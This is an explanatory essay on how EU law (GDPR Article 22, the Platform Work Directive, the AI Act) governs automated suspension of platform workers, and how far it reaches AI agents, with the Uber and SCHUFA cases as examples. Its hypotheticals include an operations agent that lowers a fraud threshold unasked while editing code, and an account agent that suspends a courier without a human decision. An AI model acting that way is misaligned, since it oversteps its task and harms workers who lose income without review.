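# Human review of automated decisions in EU platform work law, and how far it can govern AI agents

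## How software manages couriers, and which laws apply

Algorithmic management is the use of software to do a manager's work, such as assigning tasks, setting pay, and rating, disciplining and dismissing workers. It began in food delivery and ride-hailing. Simet and Bacciarelli (2026) report in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* that companies now also use it in cleaning, care work and translation, and that about 43 million people in the European Union work through apps. EU law requires a human to make the most serious decisions about these workers, and it lets workers ask for the software's decisions to be explained, reviewed and corrected. Lawmakers wrote these rights with couriers and drivers in mind. Companies have since begun to give work to AI agents, which carry out long chains of actions with little human involvement, and it is not obvious how much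 of this protection applies to them.

### From data to suspension

Daria, an invented courier, delivers meals by bicycle. While she is logged in, her phone sends the platform her position every few seconds. Customers rate her after each order and can report that their food never came. Sometimes the app prompts her for a selfie and compares it with the photo on file, because some account holders rent their accounts to other people.

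One Friday her data look bad. Tall buildings distort the GPS signal, so her phone shows her 200 metres from the customer's door when she marks an order as delivered. Two customers have reported missing meals that week. The selfie check fails because she takes the picture in the dark.

The platform's fraud software combines such signals into one score. Suppose every account starts at 20 points. The GPS gap adds 25, the two complaints add 30 and the failed selfie adds 12, for a total of 87. The software suspends any account above 80. Without anyone at the company reviewing the case, a server changes Daria's status from "active" to "suspended", the app stops offering her orders, and she receives a stock message about irregular activity. With better light, she would have passed the selfie check, scored 75 and kept working.

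Real systems are more complicated than this sum, but Uber's drivers experienced something similar. The EDPB's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, a case summary from the board of Europe's data protection authorities, describes two triggers for automatic temporary deactivation: suspected fraud and low customer reviews. If the reviews stayed low, the deactivation became permanent. The case covers incidents between 2018 and 2022 and began with complaints from 171 French drivers. The French authority, the CNIL, worked on it with the Dutch one, and its notice *Automated decisions* (2026) attributes the finding to a "complete absence of human intervention" in the process. Uber has appealed, so no court has yet confirmed the finding. It also disputes this account. Sterling's *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*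 quotes a spokesperson who said that the company's policies include human reviews.

Deactivation means restricting, suspending or closing a worker's account, which ends access to work. It has the same effect as a dismissal but often isn't called one. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), known as the Platform Work Directive, notes in its recitals (the opening paragraphs that give a law's reasons) that platforms sometimes only restrict the account and never formally end the relationship. In the directive, a restriction is any limit on a person's ability to work through the account, so leaving the app open but offering no orders also counts.

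Platform work differs from other jobs in that a worker who is dismissed may have no manager to talk to. A restaurant manager who suspected a waiter of taking food would probably ask him about it first. Daria could have explained the GPS reading and the dark photo in a minute, but the software acts on what it has recorded, which does not include her explanation. The directive's recitals describe workers who often do not know the reasons for a decision and have no human contact to discuss it with.

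There are few good figures on how often platforms in Europe wrongly deactivate workers. Simet and Bacciarelli cite a survey of platform workers in Texas by the campaign group Human Rights Watch, in which nearly a third said that an algorithm had deactivated them at least once. Nearly half of those, or roughly one in seven of all respondents, were later cleared of wrongdoing. These are workers' own reports from one American state, so the figure can't be applied directly to Europe, but it suggests that wrongful deactivations are not rare. The threat of deactivation also affects workers who never lose an account. Drivers in a dozen countries told the group's researchers that they had accepted unsafe rides because refusing could lower their ratings.

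Deactivation is the most severe form of algorithmic management, but software has also taken over other tasks from managers. The directive's list includes pricing individual jobs, setting schedules, giving instructions and offering incentives. In 2020, a court in Bologna ruled that Deliveroo's system had unlawfully penalised riders, without deactivating their accounts, by cutting their access to shifts after they missed work, even if they had been ill or on strike.

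### The three laws

The General Data Protection Regulation, or GDPR, is the oldest and broadest of the three laws. It governs nearly all use of information about identifiable people and has applied directly in every member state since May 2018. Its duties fall mainly on the controller, whoever determines the purposes and means of the processing, which in Daria's case is the platform. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that rests solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. One exception covers decisions necessary for a contract, but a company that relies on it must still let the person obtain human intervention, put their point of view and contest the outcome. *The European Union general data protection regulation* (2025) points out that much automated decision-making supplements human judgment and so seems to escape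 a rule limited to decisions based "solely" on automated processing. It expected Article 22 to be used as little as its predecessor, a "dead letter". The Uber fine has made that forecast out of date. By Sterling's account it would be the second-largest yet under the GDPR. The text of the GDPR may still change. White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that in October 2026 the member states settled their position on a package of amendments to the GDPR and other digital laws.

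The Platform Work Directive is narrower than the GDPR but gives couriers stronger protection. It covers automated decision-making systems, defined as those that take *or support* decisions significantly affecting people who do platform work. A tool that only recommends Daria's suspension to an employee is therefore covered, though Article 22 of the GDPR might not cover it. Under Article 10(5), the human decision rule, a human must take any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate an account, or any equally harmful decision. Article 11 adds rights to an explanation, to written reasons for the more serious decisions, and to a review with a reply within two weeks. The directive also limits what personal data the platform may collect and use. The platform may not collect Daria's location when she is neither working nor offering to work. It may check her selfie against her own earlier photo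 if data protection law otherwise allows that, but it may not search for her face in a database of other people's. A directive needs national laws to give it full effect, and all but four member states missed the 2 December 2026 deadline for those laws, according to *Only four EU countries met the deadline* (Stawiska, 2026).

Many couriers are self-employed, at least on paper. The directive presumes an employment relationship where the facts indicate that the platform directs and controls the work, but its rules on algorithmic management and personal data do not depend on that relationship. Article 1(2) extends them to everyone who performs platform work, with or without an employment contract. The European Union says it did this because these systems affect the data and earning opportunities of the self-employed in a similar way to those of employees. Rights to health and safety and to collective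 consultation apply only to workers. Article 11, on human review, does not apply to "business users", meaning people or firms that offer goods or services to consumers through an online intermediary as a trade or profession. For them, a 2019 regulation on fairness towards businesses that sell through platforms governs human review instead. The human decision rule in Article 10 has no such exception.

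The EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, works more like product safety law. It sorts AI systems by the risk of their use and places duties on the provider, who develops the system, and the deployer, who uses it under its own authority. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) explains that the high-risk list covers employment, the management of workers and access to self-employment, including task allocation, performance monitoring and termination. Software that decides whether Daria keeps her account belongs on that list if it counts as an AI system. The act's definition requires that a system "infers" how to produce its outputs. A model trained on past fraud cases does this, but a points table that an employee wrote by hand arguably does not. The difference hardly matters under the GDPR and the directive, since both also cover automation without inference. The act's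 high-risk duties, such as risk management, logging and human oversight, apply to the system as a whole, so they affect Daria's suspension less directly than a right to have a person review it.

### What an AI agent adds

The AI Act does not define "agent" either. Nannini and colleagues describe an agent as a system that breaks a goal into smaller tasks and decides their order, uses outside tools such as databases or payment systems, carries out intermediate steps without approval for each, changes things in the outside world, and adjusts its plan based on the results. A language model, the technology behind chatbots, usually does the planning. Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, gives an everyday example in *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026). An agent notices a business trip in an employee's calendar, contacts hotels, checks exchange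 rates, transport and the news, buys the tickets and sends the employee an itinerary. An office assistant could do the same job with the same data, and the authority suggests starting the legal analysis from that comparison.

Engineers had fixed the inputs and threshold of Daria's fraud score before she logged in, and anyone could repeat the calculation and get 87. An agent instructed to reduce losses from undelivered food would instead choose its own steps. It might read her messages to the support desk, compare her GPS trail with those of other couriers in the same street, write to a customer, hold back her pay for two orders and suspend her the next day after a third complaint. On another run it might take the steps in a different order, or stop earlier. This can help her, because an agent that checked the other couriers' trails could discover that GPS is always wrong in that street and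 close the case, which the points table could never do.

Using an agent also makes the decision harder to find. With the score, a rule turned a number into a suspension at a single moment. With the agent, the choice to look at the courier's messages or to believe a customer may have settled the matter several steps before anything happened to her account. *Beyond Disclosure* (2026) argues that data protection law and the AI Act cover one step or one system at a time, not the whole chain. Its example is a chatbot that remembers something a person told it in a supportive conversation. A hint about their health later surfaces in another setting, and an insurer's software raises the premium. The harm depends on every step, but no single step shows the whole problem. The paper acknowledges that the second step may already break the GDPR's rule against using data for a new purpose. That seems right,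 so existing law can offer some protection, but somebody still has to find that step.

Before an agent starts, controllers are also supposed to know what data they will use and why. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) notes that this is hard to specify in advance when the agent chooses its sources as it goes. The British data protection authority, the ICO, expects automated decision-making to increase as agents take on more complex tasks, and warns against defining purposes so broadly that they would permit nearly anything.

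Data protection authorities and legal scholars already apply Article 22 to agents. The AEPD tells organisations to check whether an agent's work includes decisions that fall under the article and, if so, to meet its conditions and provide its safeguards. Nannini and colleagues link agents that screen and rank job applicants to the same provision. In one analysis in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), an agent that closes an account is not a person, so the controller that deployed it is responsible, and Article 22 applies if the process is solely automated. The book calls this analysis "the simplest and the least adequate", because it leaves open whether the agent had the authority to act and whether anyone can undo the action. Courts need not follow this guidance or scholarship.

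The AEPD also says that an agent that compiles news summaries for staff based on their declared interests makes no decision covered by Article 22. An agent that sends files by email usually makes none either, but it can still leak personal data, and the AEPD advises building in ways to reverse such actions.

### Two invented agents

The *account agent* works for a delivery platform like Daria's, which has instructed it to keep losses from fraud and failed deliveries low. It reads couriers' messages to the support desk, customers' complaints and location records, and it has tools to withhold pay and suspend accounts. The directive bars it from using some material, such as couriers' private conversations with each other. All three laws apply to this agent. Article 22 and the human decision rule are meant for decisions such as suspensions, and the AI Act lists the system as high-risk because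 it manages workers.

The *operations agent* works in a company's back office, where it pays suppliers and changes software. Nannini and colleagues include similar jobs in their survey of agent types. One agent extracts figures from PDF invoices, checks them against purchase orders and triggers payment, while others write and test code or patch running systems. The operations agent's mistakes are likely to cause double payments or website outages. It usually doesn't make decisions about individuals, so most of the rights that couriers have would apply to no one.

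There can be exceptions, though. A supplier may be a sole trader who depends on that invoice for a living, and the company may be the delivery platform itself. Suppose the operations agent lowered the fraud threshold from 80 to 70 while tidying up some code. The software would then suspend every courier with a score of 75, the score Daria would have had in better light, even though the agent had made no decision about her.

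Daria's protection consists of a human decision, an explanation, a review and a correction. Which of these parts work for the account agent, and which for the operations agent?

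## Which decisions the rules cover

All of Daria's protections depend on the law recognising that a decision has been made. If it doesn't, she has nothing to contest, however much income she has lost. Lawmakers wrote both Article 22 of the GDPR and the Platform Work Directive with identifiable events in mind, such as the refusal of a loan or the closing of an account, but the two laws differ in which decisions they cover.

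### The conditions in Article 22

In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, held that Article 22(1) applies only if three conditions are met: there must be a decision, it must be "based solely on automated processing", and it must have legal or similarly significant effects.

The GDPR does not define "decision". The court read the word broadly, partly because under recital 71 a decision "may include a measure". The recital's examples are the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without human intervention. When a server changes Daria's status to "suspended", that easily counts as a decision, even if nobody at the company would say they had decided anything about her.

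"Solely" is the easiest condition for a company to avoid. If an employee looks at Daria's score of 87 and clicks "suspend", the company can argue that a human made the decision, but this argument fails if the click was a formality.

A legal effect is a change in someone's rights, such as the end of a contract. For "similarly significant" effects, the AEPD repeats criteria that a working party of Europe's data protection authorities adopted in 2017. The decision must have the potential to significantly affect a person's circumstances, behaviour or choices, to have a prolonged or permanent impact on them, or, in the most extreme cases, to exclude or discriminate against them. Losing an account that provides someone's income should meet these criteria, but a two-day delay in paying Daria €9 probably would not.

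The wording of Article 22 suggests a right that Daria would have to claim. The CJEU treats it as a prohibition instead, so the company breaks the law even if she never objects. Article 22(2) allows three exceptions:

- The decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract between the person and the company.
- EU or national law authorises the decision and lays down suitable safeguards.
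- The person has explicitly consented.

The consent exception requires the same safeguards as the contract exception, including human intervention. Article 22(4) also limits the use of sensitive data, such as data about health or trade union membership. Automated decisions may use such data only with suitable safeguards, and only with explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest.

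The consent exception is of little use to platforms. According to recital 39 of the directive, people doing platform work often cannot refuse consent without harming their position, so platforms should not rely on it. Authorisation by law could matter more, because recital 71 of the GDPR mentions fraud monitoring as something a law might permit. Most platforms would probably turn to the contract exception and argue that they cannot check 20,000 couriers for fraud without software. Whether that argument succeeds depends on how strictly a court reads "necessary". On a strict reading, it fails whenever a person could have made the decision.

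### SCHUFA: when a score is the decision

*OQ v Land Hessen* is better known as SCHUFA, after the German credit agency involved. SCHUFA estimates how likely people are to repay a loan by comparing them with groups that have similar characteristics, and it sends the resulting score to lenders. One lender refused a loan to a woman known in the case as OQ after receiving negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to give her the data it held and to delete entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but it treated the individual factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also said that it only supplied information and that its clients made the decisions.

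OQ complained to the data protection authority of the state of Hesse in 2018. The authority rejected the complaint in 2020, and she went to the administrative court in Wiesbaden. People subject to an automated decision have a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The court noted that if only the bank had decided, as SCHUFA argued, SCHUFA would not owe OQ this information. The bank might owe it but could not provide it, because SCHUFA had never told the bank how it calculated the score. The court therefore asked the CJEU whether calculating the score was itself an automated decision.

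In December 2023, the CJEU held that a credit score produced by the agency SCHUFA was itself an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR, provided that the lender "draws strongly" on it. The Wiesbaden court had found that banks refused the loan in almost all cases when the score was poor, so the score itself significantly affected the applicant, OQ. The decision was also solely automated, as Article 22 requires, because software did all of the scoring. The CJEU reasoned that if the score had counted only as preparation for the bank's decision, companies could have avoided Article 22 by dividing the work between them. SCHUFA's scoring was therefore unlawful unless one of the article's exceptions covered it. The Wiesbaden court had serious doubts that the relevant German statute provided such an exception, because it regulated the use of scores and not their calculation.

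The judgment makes it harder to escape Article 22 by adding a human at the end. Suppose a software company sells fraud scores to Daria's platform, and an employee there suspends 98 of every 100 couriers the software flags. The score is then very likely itself a decision. If the employee suspends only 60 of the 100, the case for calling it one is much weaker. The court gave no percentage. A commentary on Verfassungsblog (2023), a forum for constitutional law, points out that the result depends on a factual finding about how lenders behave. The same formula could therefore fall under Article 22 when one client uses it but not when another does, and the software company could not tell which by examining its own code.

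The SCHUFA judgment applies less clearly if the platform calculates the score itself. The court was concerned with a three-party arrangement in which one company held the information and another took the final step. Daria's platform has both the score and the power to suspend her, so it cannot claim not to know how the score works. But it could still describe the score as mere preparation and leave the final step to an employee, which is the kind of evasion that worried the court. The broad meaning of "decision" leaves room to extend the judgment to this case, but the judgment does not settle it.

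### "Taken or supported"

The Platform Work Directive avoids much of this argument because it also covers software that only supports a decision. Daria can ask for an explanation whether the employee follows the score 98% of the time or 60% of the time. Under recital 55, the platform's duties also apply if an outside company runs the software.

The directive's duties begin at different levels of harm. The limits on using data, such as the ban on reading couriers' private conversations, apply to any automated system that takes or supports decisions affecting couriers "in any manner". The platform must also tell couriers the categories of such decisions, which would include software's decisions about whose support messages an employee reads first. The right to an explanation in Article 11(1) covers decisions by automated decision-making systems, which the directive defines by their significant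 effects on people who do platform work. The platform must give written reasons for a shorter list of decisions: restricting, suspending or terminating an account, refusing payment, deciding someone's contractual status, and other decisions that have similar effects or concern the essential aspects of the relationship.

The rule on refused payments sets no minimum amount. If the platform's software refuses to pay Daria for a €9 delivery, she is entitled to written reasons, although losing €9 is probably not a significant enough effect for Article 22 to apply.

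Article 10(5) requires a human to decide on suspensions and does not mention automated systems, so nobody has to prove that a suspension was solely automated, or even that software supported it, for the rule to apply.

The directive applies to far fewer organisations than the GDPR, however. To count as a digital labour platform, an organisation must provide a service at a customer's request, at least partly by electronic means, and organising individuals' paid work must be an essential part of that service. A warehouse operator that uses the same fraud software to score its own staff is not a platform. Its employees can rely on Article 22 of the GDPR and on ordinary employment law, but they have no right under the directive to an explanation of a decision that software only supported.

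### Falling search rankings

Some of the most damaging things a platform does to a worker involve no visible decision. Ines, an invented cleaner, gets work through an app that shows customers a list of available cleaners. In March she usually appears fourth and gets twelve bookings a week. By May she usually appears thirtieth and gets five. Her account is still open, her rating is good, and the platform has sent her no message. The software creates a new list for every search from ratings, prices, response times and other data, so she may have dropped because of something she did or because forty new cleaners joined.

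Article 22 fits this case badly. Even if each list counts as a decision about Ines, she loses at most one booking per search, which is unlikely to be a significant effect. Over hundreds of searches, though, she has lost more than half of her bookings. SCHUFA offers one way to deal with this. If the app gives each cleaner an internal quality score, and a low score puts someone near the bottom of almost every list, the score resembles a decision more than any single list does. But the app may not use such a score, and may instead weigh all the data afresh for each customer.

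Recital 49 of the directive comes closer to Ines's problem, because it refers to an explanation for "a decision, the lack of a decision or a set of decisions". Her rankings look like a set of decisions, and if the app had stopped offering her work altogether, that might be the lack of one. Article 11(1), which creates the right, mentions only "any decision". Recitals help courts to interpret a law, but they cannot create a right that its articles do not contain. Article 11(1) should still cover a set of decisions, since each one is a decision. The lack of a decision is harder, because a platform can answer that it has nothing to explain. Ines could reply that not offering work is itself a choice, and recital 49 would support her. National parliaments could also settle the matter by copying the recital's longer wording into their laws, since the directive sets only a minimum.

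The reason for the drop also matters, because limiting access to assignments can count as restricting the account. If the app moved Ines down the list as a penalty for cancelling a booking, it arguably restricted her account, and a human should have made that decision. If she dropped because forty new cleaners overtook her, there was no restriction. She sees the same drop on her phone in both cases, so she needs the explanation to find out whether she had a right to a human decision.

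Ines does have a right to general information. The platform must disclose the main parameters of its automated decision-making systems, their relative importance, and how a worker's data and behaviour influence the outcome. She could learn from this that late replies count against her, but not that they caused her drop in May.

A website that lists local cleaners without organising their work is not a digital labour platform under recital 20. If Ines used a site like that, the directive would not apply to her rankings.

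### Business users

Some workers on genuine platforms also lose part of the directive's protection, because Article 11(5) excludes those who are business users from all of Article 11. They lose the explanation, the written reasons and the review. They have to rely instead on Regulation (EU) 2019/1150, which concerns fairness towards businesses. It requires intermediaries to give reasons when they restrict or suspend an account, to state what determines search rankings and, unless they are small companies, to handle complaints internally.

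Ines could well be a business user. If she is self-employed and sells cleaning to households through an online intermediary, she has to rely on the 2019 regulation for reasons and complaints. Daria's position is less clear, because she delivers a restaurant's meals and does not obviously offer her own service to the person who ordered them. Two self-employed people who depend equally on an app could therefore have different rights when they ask why it suspended them. The exclusion leaves the human decision rule, the data limits and the general information duties in place for both.

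In November 2025, the European Commission proposed to repeal the 2019 regulation as part of the Digital Omnibus, its package of amendments to EU digital laws. A complete repeal would have left Article 11(5) referring to a law that no longer existed. A platform could have argued from the words "shall not apply" that business users remained excluded from Article 11, which would have left them with neither set of rights. Business users could have answered, with support from the recitals, that the exclusion exists only because other rules take precedence, so it should lapse with those rules. Amending Article 11(5) at the same time as the repeal could solve the problem.

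The member states' governments, which negotiate in the Council of the EU, preferred to keep part of the regulation. *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), an April note from the Council's presidency, proposed keeping the articles on terms and conditions, ranking, differentiated treatment and enforcement indefinitely, and repealing others on two different dates. Article 4, on restrictions and suspensions, was not among those to be kept indefinitely. A second note, *Omnibus VII (Digital)* (2026), kept this compromise in June and added a review every three years. If the compromise becomes law, Ines's right to know why an intermediary suspended her will be less secure than her right to know how rankings work.

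### Attempts to change Article 22

In the Digital Omnibus, the Commission also proposed to replace the Article 22 right not to be subject to automated decisions with a list of cases in which companies may take them. Under its text, an automated decision could be necessary for a contract even if a human could have taken it. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of the Austrian Chamber of Labour, counted this among the proposals that would make automated decisions easier.

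The change from a right to a list may matter less than it appears to, because the CJEU already treats Article 22 as a prohibition with exceptions. The new meaning of "necessary" would have had a larger effect. Daria's platform could hire people to examine suspected fraud, so on a strict reading it does not need software to decide. Under the Commission's text, being able to hire them would no longer have counted against the platform.

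The Council resisted the proposal to weaken Article 22, but did not remove it entirely. In its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), EDRi, a network of European digital rights groups, welcomed an early Council text that appeared to remove the changes to the article's structure. EDRi's article *The Digital Omnibus* described the proposal to weaken Article 22 as "no longer present". According to the Council of the EU's April note, the next version kept the prohibition and its form as a right, but recital 38 clarified that, for contracts, companies should not have to show that a decision could be taken *only* by automated means. This kept the Commission's looser idea of necessity in a recital, where it would guide courts less firmly than in the article itself.

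The presidency's June note lists the main ways the Council's text would simplify the GDPR, and Article 22 is not among them. The member states agreed their final negotiating position on 21 October 2026. Reports on the agreement by White and by Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, concentrate on the definition of personal data, AI training and cookies, and neither mentions a change to Article 22. The text runs to 179 pages, according to *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* (Rijo, 2026), so a clarification in one recital could easily go unreported. The lack of any mention therefore does not establish that the Council dropped it.

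The European Parliament still has to adopt a position before it can negotiate with the Council. Ströbele Romero (2026), in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co*, found Parliament's political groups far apart in early October, and Rudl expects a position in February. Until Parliament and the Council agree on a new law, Article 22 applies in its current form.

A looser Article 22 would not let platforms suspend couriers automatically, because the directive separately requires a human to decide. It would matter more for decisions that significantly affect someone's income but fall short of suspension, such as a lasting cut in pay per job. Workers outside platforms would also be affected, since Article 22 is the main limit on automated decisions about them.

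Britain has already gone further. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaces Article 22 of the UK GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D, which remove the general prohibition on solely automated decisions but keep a stricter rule for sensitive data. A decision is solely automated if it has no meaningful human involvement, a test that EU law leaves to guidance and courts. In cases without sensitive data, a company may take significant decisions automatically if it informs the person, lets them give their side, and provides human intervention and a way to contest the result. Ministers can specify by regulation what counts as meaningful involvement or a similarly significant effect. A courier in Leeds would therefore usually have to challenge an automated suspension afterwards, whereas a platform in Lyon should not suspend a courier automatically.

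### Finding the decision in an agent's work

Suppose the delivery platform's account agent handles Daria's case over four days. It reads a customer's complaint and judges it credible. It compares her GPS trail with those of other couriers, delays €11 in pay and writes "probable fraud" in its notes. After another complaint, it suspends her.

| Step | A decision under Article 22? | Position under the directive |
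|---|---|---|
| Judges the complaint credible | Only if later steps depend heavily on it | Supports later decisions |
| Compares GPS trails | No, it gathers evidence | Supports later decisions |
| Delays €11 in pay | Probably not, the effect is too small | Explanation available; written reasons if it refuses payment |
| Writes "probable fraud" | Possibly, by analogy with SCHUFA | Supports later decisions |
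| Suspends the account | Yes | Unlawful, since a human must decide |

If the agent suspends Daria itself, there is little need to look for an earlier decision, because the suspension is a decision made by software alone and it deprives her of income. The earlier steps become important once the platform obeys the directive and has an employee make the final decision, so that the agent only recommends a suspension. If the employee really considers the case, the suspension is no longer solely automated, and Article 22 can apply only if the recommendation or the note behind it counts as a decision.

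SCHUFA would support that argument if the employee nearly always agreed with the agent. The judgment is harder to apply to the note. Banks received the same kind of score for every applicant, so the Wiesbaden court could consider how they generally responded to a low one. The agent writes its notes in ordinary language and may phrase them differently each time or leave them out, so there may be no large group of identical notes to compare.

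Engineers could investigate by rerunning the case 100 times with the note and 100 times without it, keeping the other evidence the same. If the agent recommended suspension in 90 runs with the note and 15 without it, that would be good evidence that the note determined the recommendation. They would still need to check how often the employee followed such recommendations. The CJEU has not considered evidence of this kind, and producing it for every courier who complained would be expensive.

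Daria has less to prove under the directive. She can ask for an explanation of the suspension because the agent supported it, even if she can't show which note mattered most. The phrase "set of decisions" in recital 49 also fits an agent better than a points table, since the agent may have made several small choices that harmed her only in combination. If she wrote to the support desk and the agent never passed her message on, she might call that the "lack of a decision", but she would face the same uncertainty about Article 11 as Ines.

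The AEPD does not regard everything an agent does as an Article 22 decision. An agent can be one component of a process in which people and other software do the rest, so the whole process has to be examined. The authority also treats the agent's autonomy as the organisation's choice, so the organisation can decide which actions the agent may carry out unsupervised. This is a practical starting point because a platform can list actions such as "suspend account" and "withhold pay" before the agent starts work, though it cannot list every judgment the agent will make before taking them. The AEPD's criteria for a significant effect can be used to assess how serious a suspension is, but not to identify which of those judgments caused it.

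### When nobody is the subject

The operations agent raises the question much less often, because its mistakes rarely involve a decision about an individual. If it rejects a valid invoice from a large supplier, the supplier may suffer, but a company has no rights under Article 22. A faulty software update could take the delivery app offline for a Friday evening and cost thousands of couriers their earnings without any of them being the subject of a decision.

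The GDPR protects sole traders because they are individuals. If the agent wrongly rejects a sole trader's €2,400 invoice as a duplicate and the trader cannot pay the rent, Article 22 may well apply. The company could argue that automated checking was necessary to perform the contract, but it would then have to offer human intervention. The directive would not help the trader, because supplying the company is not platform work.

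The AEPD expects organisations to manage automated actions as risks even where Article 22 does not apply. Risk management suits the Friday outage better than a right of review, because no courier could ask the platform to reverse a decision about them.

The hardest case is the operations agent's change to Daria's fraud threshold, from 80 to 70. The agent processes no data about her in making this change, so the edit is unlikely to be an automated decision under Article 22, even though it determines what happens to every courier who scores 75. The decision about an individual comes later, when the fraud software or an employee applies the new threshold. A reviewer who then looks only at that courier's file will see a score of 75 and a limit of 70, and may conclude that the suspension was correct. The directive requires platforms to inform workers before introducing changes that affect working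 conditions, which should include this one, but someone at the platform first has to notice that the agent made it.

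## When a human must take the decision

EU law can give a person three different roles in a suspension like Daria's. The human decision rule, Article 10(5) of the Platform Work Directive, requires a person to take the decision, so her account stays open until someone does. Article 22 of the GDPR requires only enough human involvement that the decision does not rest "solely" on automated processing, though software may do most of it. If the contract exception lets the platform fully automate the decision, a person has to step in only afterwards, if Daria asks. The directive also lets her request a review. *Directive Summary Platform Work Directive* (2024), from Equinet, the European network of equality bodies, lists this review separately from the human decision on suspensions.

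Meeting one of these duties does not excuse a platform from the other. If an employee properly decides to suspend Daria, the platform still owes her a review when she asks for one. If software made the decision, offering her a review afterwards does not correct that breach. A right that depends on a request also doesn't help people who don't know they can make one. PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026) mentions research by the Dutch data protection authority in which nearly two in five residents did not know of their right to human intervention in automated decisions.

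### What counts as involvement

Europe's data protection authorities treat a decision as fully automated if employees merely rubber-stamp it, as Gellert, van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021) point out in *The Ola & Uber judgments*. A company therefore cannot avoid Article 22 by having someone click "confirm" on every case. The authorities took this position in their guidelines on automated decisions (WP251), adopted in 2017 and revised in 2018. Metikoš (2023), in the Dutch case note *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, restates the core of the guidelines: human involvement must be more than symbolic, and it must come from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. Under WP251, this person should also consider all the relevant data, and companies should record how much human involvement there is, and at what stage, when they assess the risks of the processing.

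Meaningful human involvement therefore means that the reviewer has the competence, information and authority to change the outcome, and uses them. The guidelines do not bind courts, and they leave companies to work out the details. The Dutch authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, tried to fill in some of these. Its *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025) drew on the guidelines, research, a few court decisions and its own staff's experience. PPC Land's *Dutch regulator seeks input on meaningful human intervention in algorithmic decisions* reports that the draft warned about time pressure and unclear screens, either of which can change the outcome. The final version followed in July 2025 and, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* (2025), requires reviewers to consider relevant factors beyond the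 algorithm's inputs. In Daria's case, these would include the tall buildings in the customer's street, which the fraud score does not take into account.

### The Uber deactivation case

Four Uber drivers tested these criteria in court after the company closed their accounts for alleged fraud. They sued in Amsterdam because a Dutch company, Uber B.V., owns the app. Uber's software used dozens of rules to check for fraud and flagged possible cases. Uber accused drivers of posing as both passenger and driver to collect cancellation fees, or of manipulating the app to find the more expensive rides before accepting them (van Helden, 2021, *Amsterdam District Court rules on automated decision-making Uber*).

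Each driver received a message announcing the deactivation. According to BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, a law firm's summary, three of the messages gave no details of the alleged fraud, while the message to the driver listed as plaintiff 3 described the behaviour. Uber told all four drivers that the decision was final and that it would not reactivate their accounts. In an August 2020 email, it added that it might notify the police in some circumstances.

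Uber denied that software had made these decisions. It said a specialised risk team investigated every fraud signal, following internal protocols and using its own knowledge and experience, and that two members of the team had to agree before Uber deactivated an account. But Uber's privacy notice at the time gave the deactivation of fraudulent users as an example of automated decision-making.

The Amsterdam District Court nevertheless accepted Uber's account on 11 March 2021 and found meaningful human intervention. Gellert and colleagues explain that Dutch civil procedure treats an uncontested statement as proven, and the drivers had not contested Uber's description of the team. Gellert and colleagues considered the case "clear-cut" because a whole team had taken the decisions. According to WageIndicator's *March 2021*, two of the drivers still won access to the personal data behind their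 deactivations because Uber had not told them what they were accused of doing. UK Human Rights Blog's *Amsterdam Court orders reinstatement of Uber drivers dismissed by algorithm* (2021) covers a separate judgment about other drivers.

On 4 April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal reversed the finding for three of the four drivers. Uber had not shown that its team's work was "much more than a purely symbolic act", so the court held that the deactivations were solely automated and that Uber had infringed Article 22. *Historic digital rights win for WIE and the ADCU* (2023), a press release from Worker Info Exchange, which supported the drivers, quotes the judgment on how the deactivations harmed them. The drivers could no longer earn through the app or recoup what they had invested in their work, and the accusations might affect their taxi licences. Uber had also ended its agreements with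 them, which was a legal effect. The court also found that Uber had profiled the drivers by using their data to assess their reliability and behaviour.

The court found several gaps in Uber's evidence of human involvement:

- Uber did not explain how its employees had influenced the decisions.
- It did not make clear what qualifications or knowledge those employees had.
- Nothing showed that anyone had contacted the three drivers or let them give their side.
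- The court had no examples or figures of drivers whom the team had contacted after a first warning and a temporary block, and whose cases it had then decided on the basis of that conversation. WageIndicator's *April 2023* reports this point and places the team in Krakow.

Plaintiff 3 lost because the court found it plausible enough that a human had actually intervened. Uber stated that someone had interviewed this driver before the deactivation, and nobody disputed it.

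The Court of Appeal found only that Uber had failed to prove the employees in Krakow had done enough, so another company with the same process and better records might win. The outcome for plaintiff 3 also rested on an undisputed statement, as the 2021 judgment had. A worker who suspects that a review was a formality should therefore say so in court, and ask for evidence of what happened in their own case as well as a description of the usual procedure.

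The drivers went back to court because Uber had not given them the information that the appeal judges had ordered. *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply*, a statement by the drivers' union ADCU, reports that Uber again described the human review and insisted that the decisions had not been automated. The District Court rejected this argument in October 2023.

### Five questions about a review

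The judgment and the guidelines suggest five questions to ask about any claim that a person was involved. No court has adopted them as a formal test.

| Question | What Uber offered | What would be better evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Who reviewed the case? | Two members of a risk team, with unknown qualifications | The reviewer's role, training and experience with this kind of fraud |
| With what information? | The software's signal and unspecified "other facts"; no contact with three of the drivers | A list of what the reviewer opened, including the worker's own account |
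| For how long? | Apparently not an issue in court | The times at which the reviewer opened and closed the file |
| With what power? | A rule that two employees must agree | Cases in which reviewers rejected the software's suggestion |
| With what record? | Internal protocols | Notes that the reviewer made at the time, in this case |

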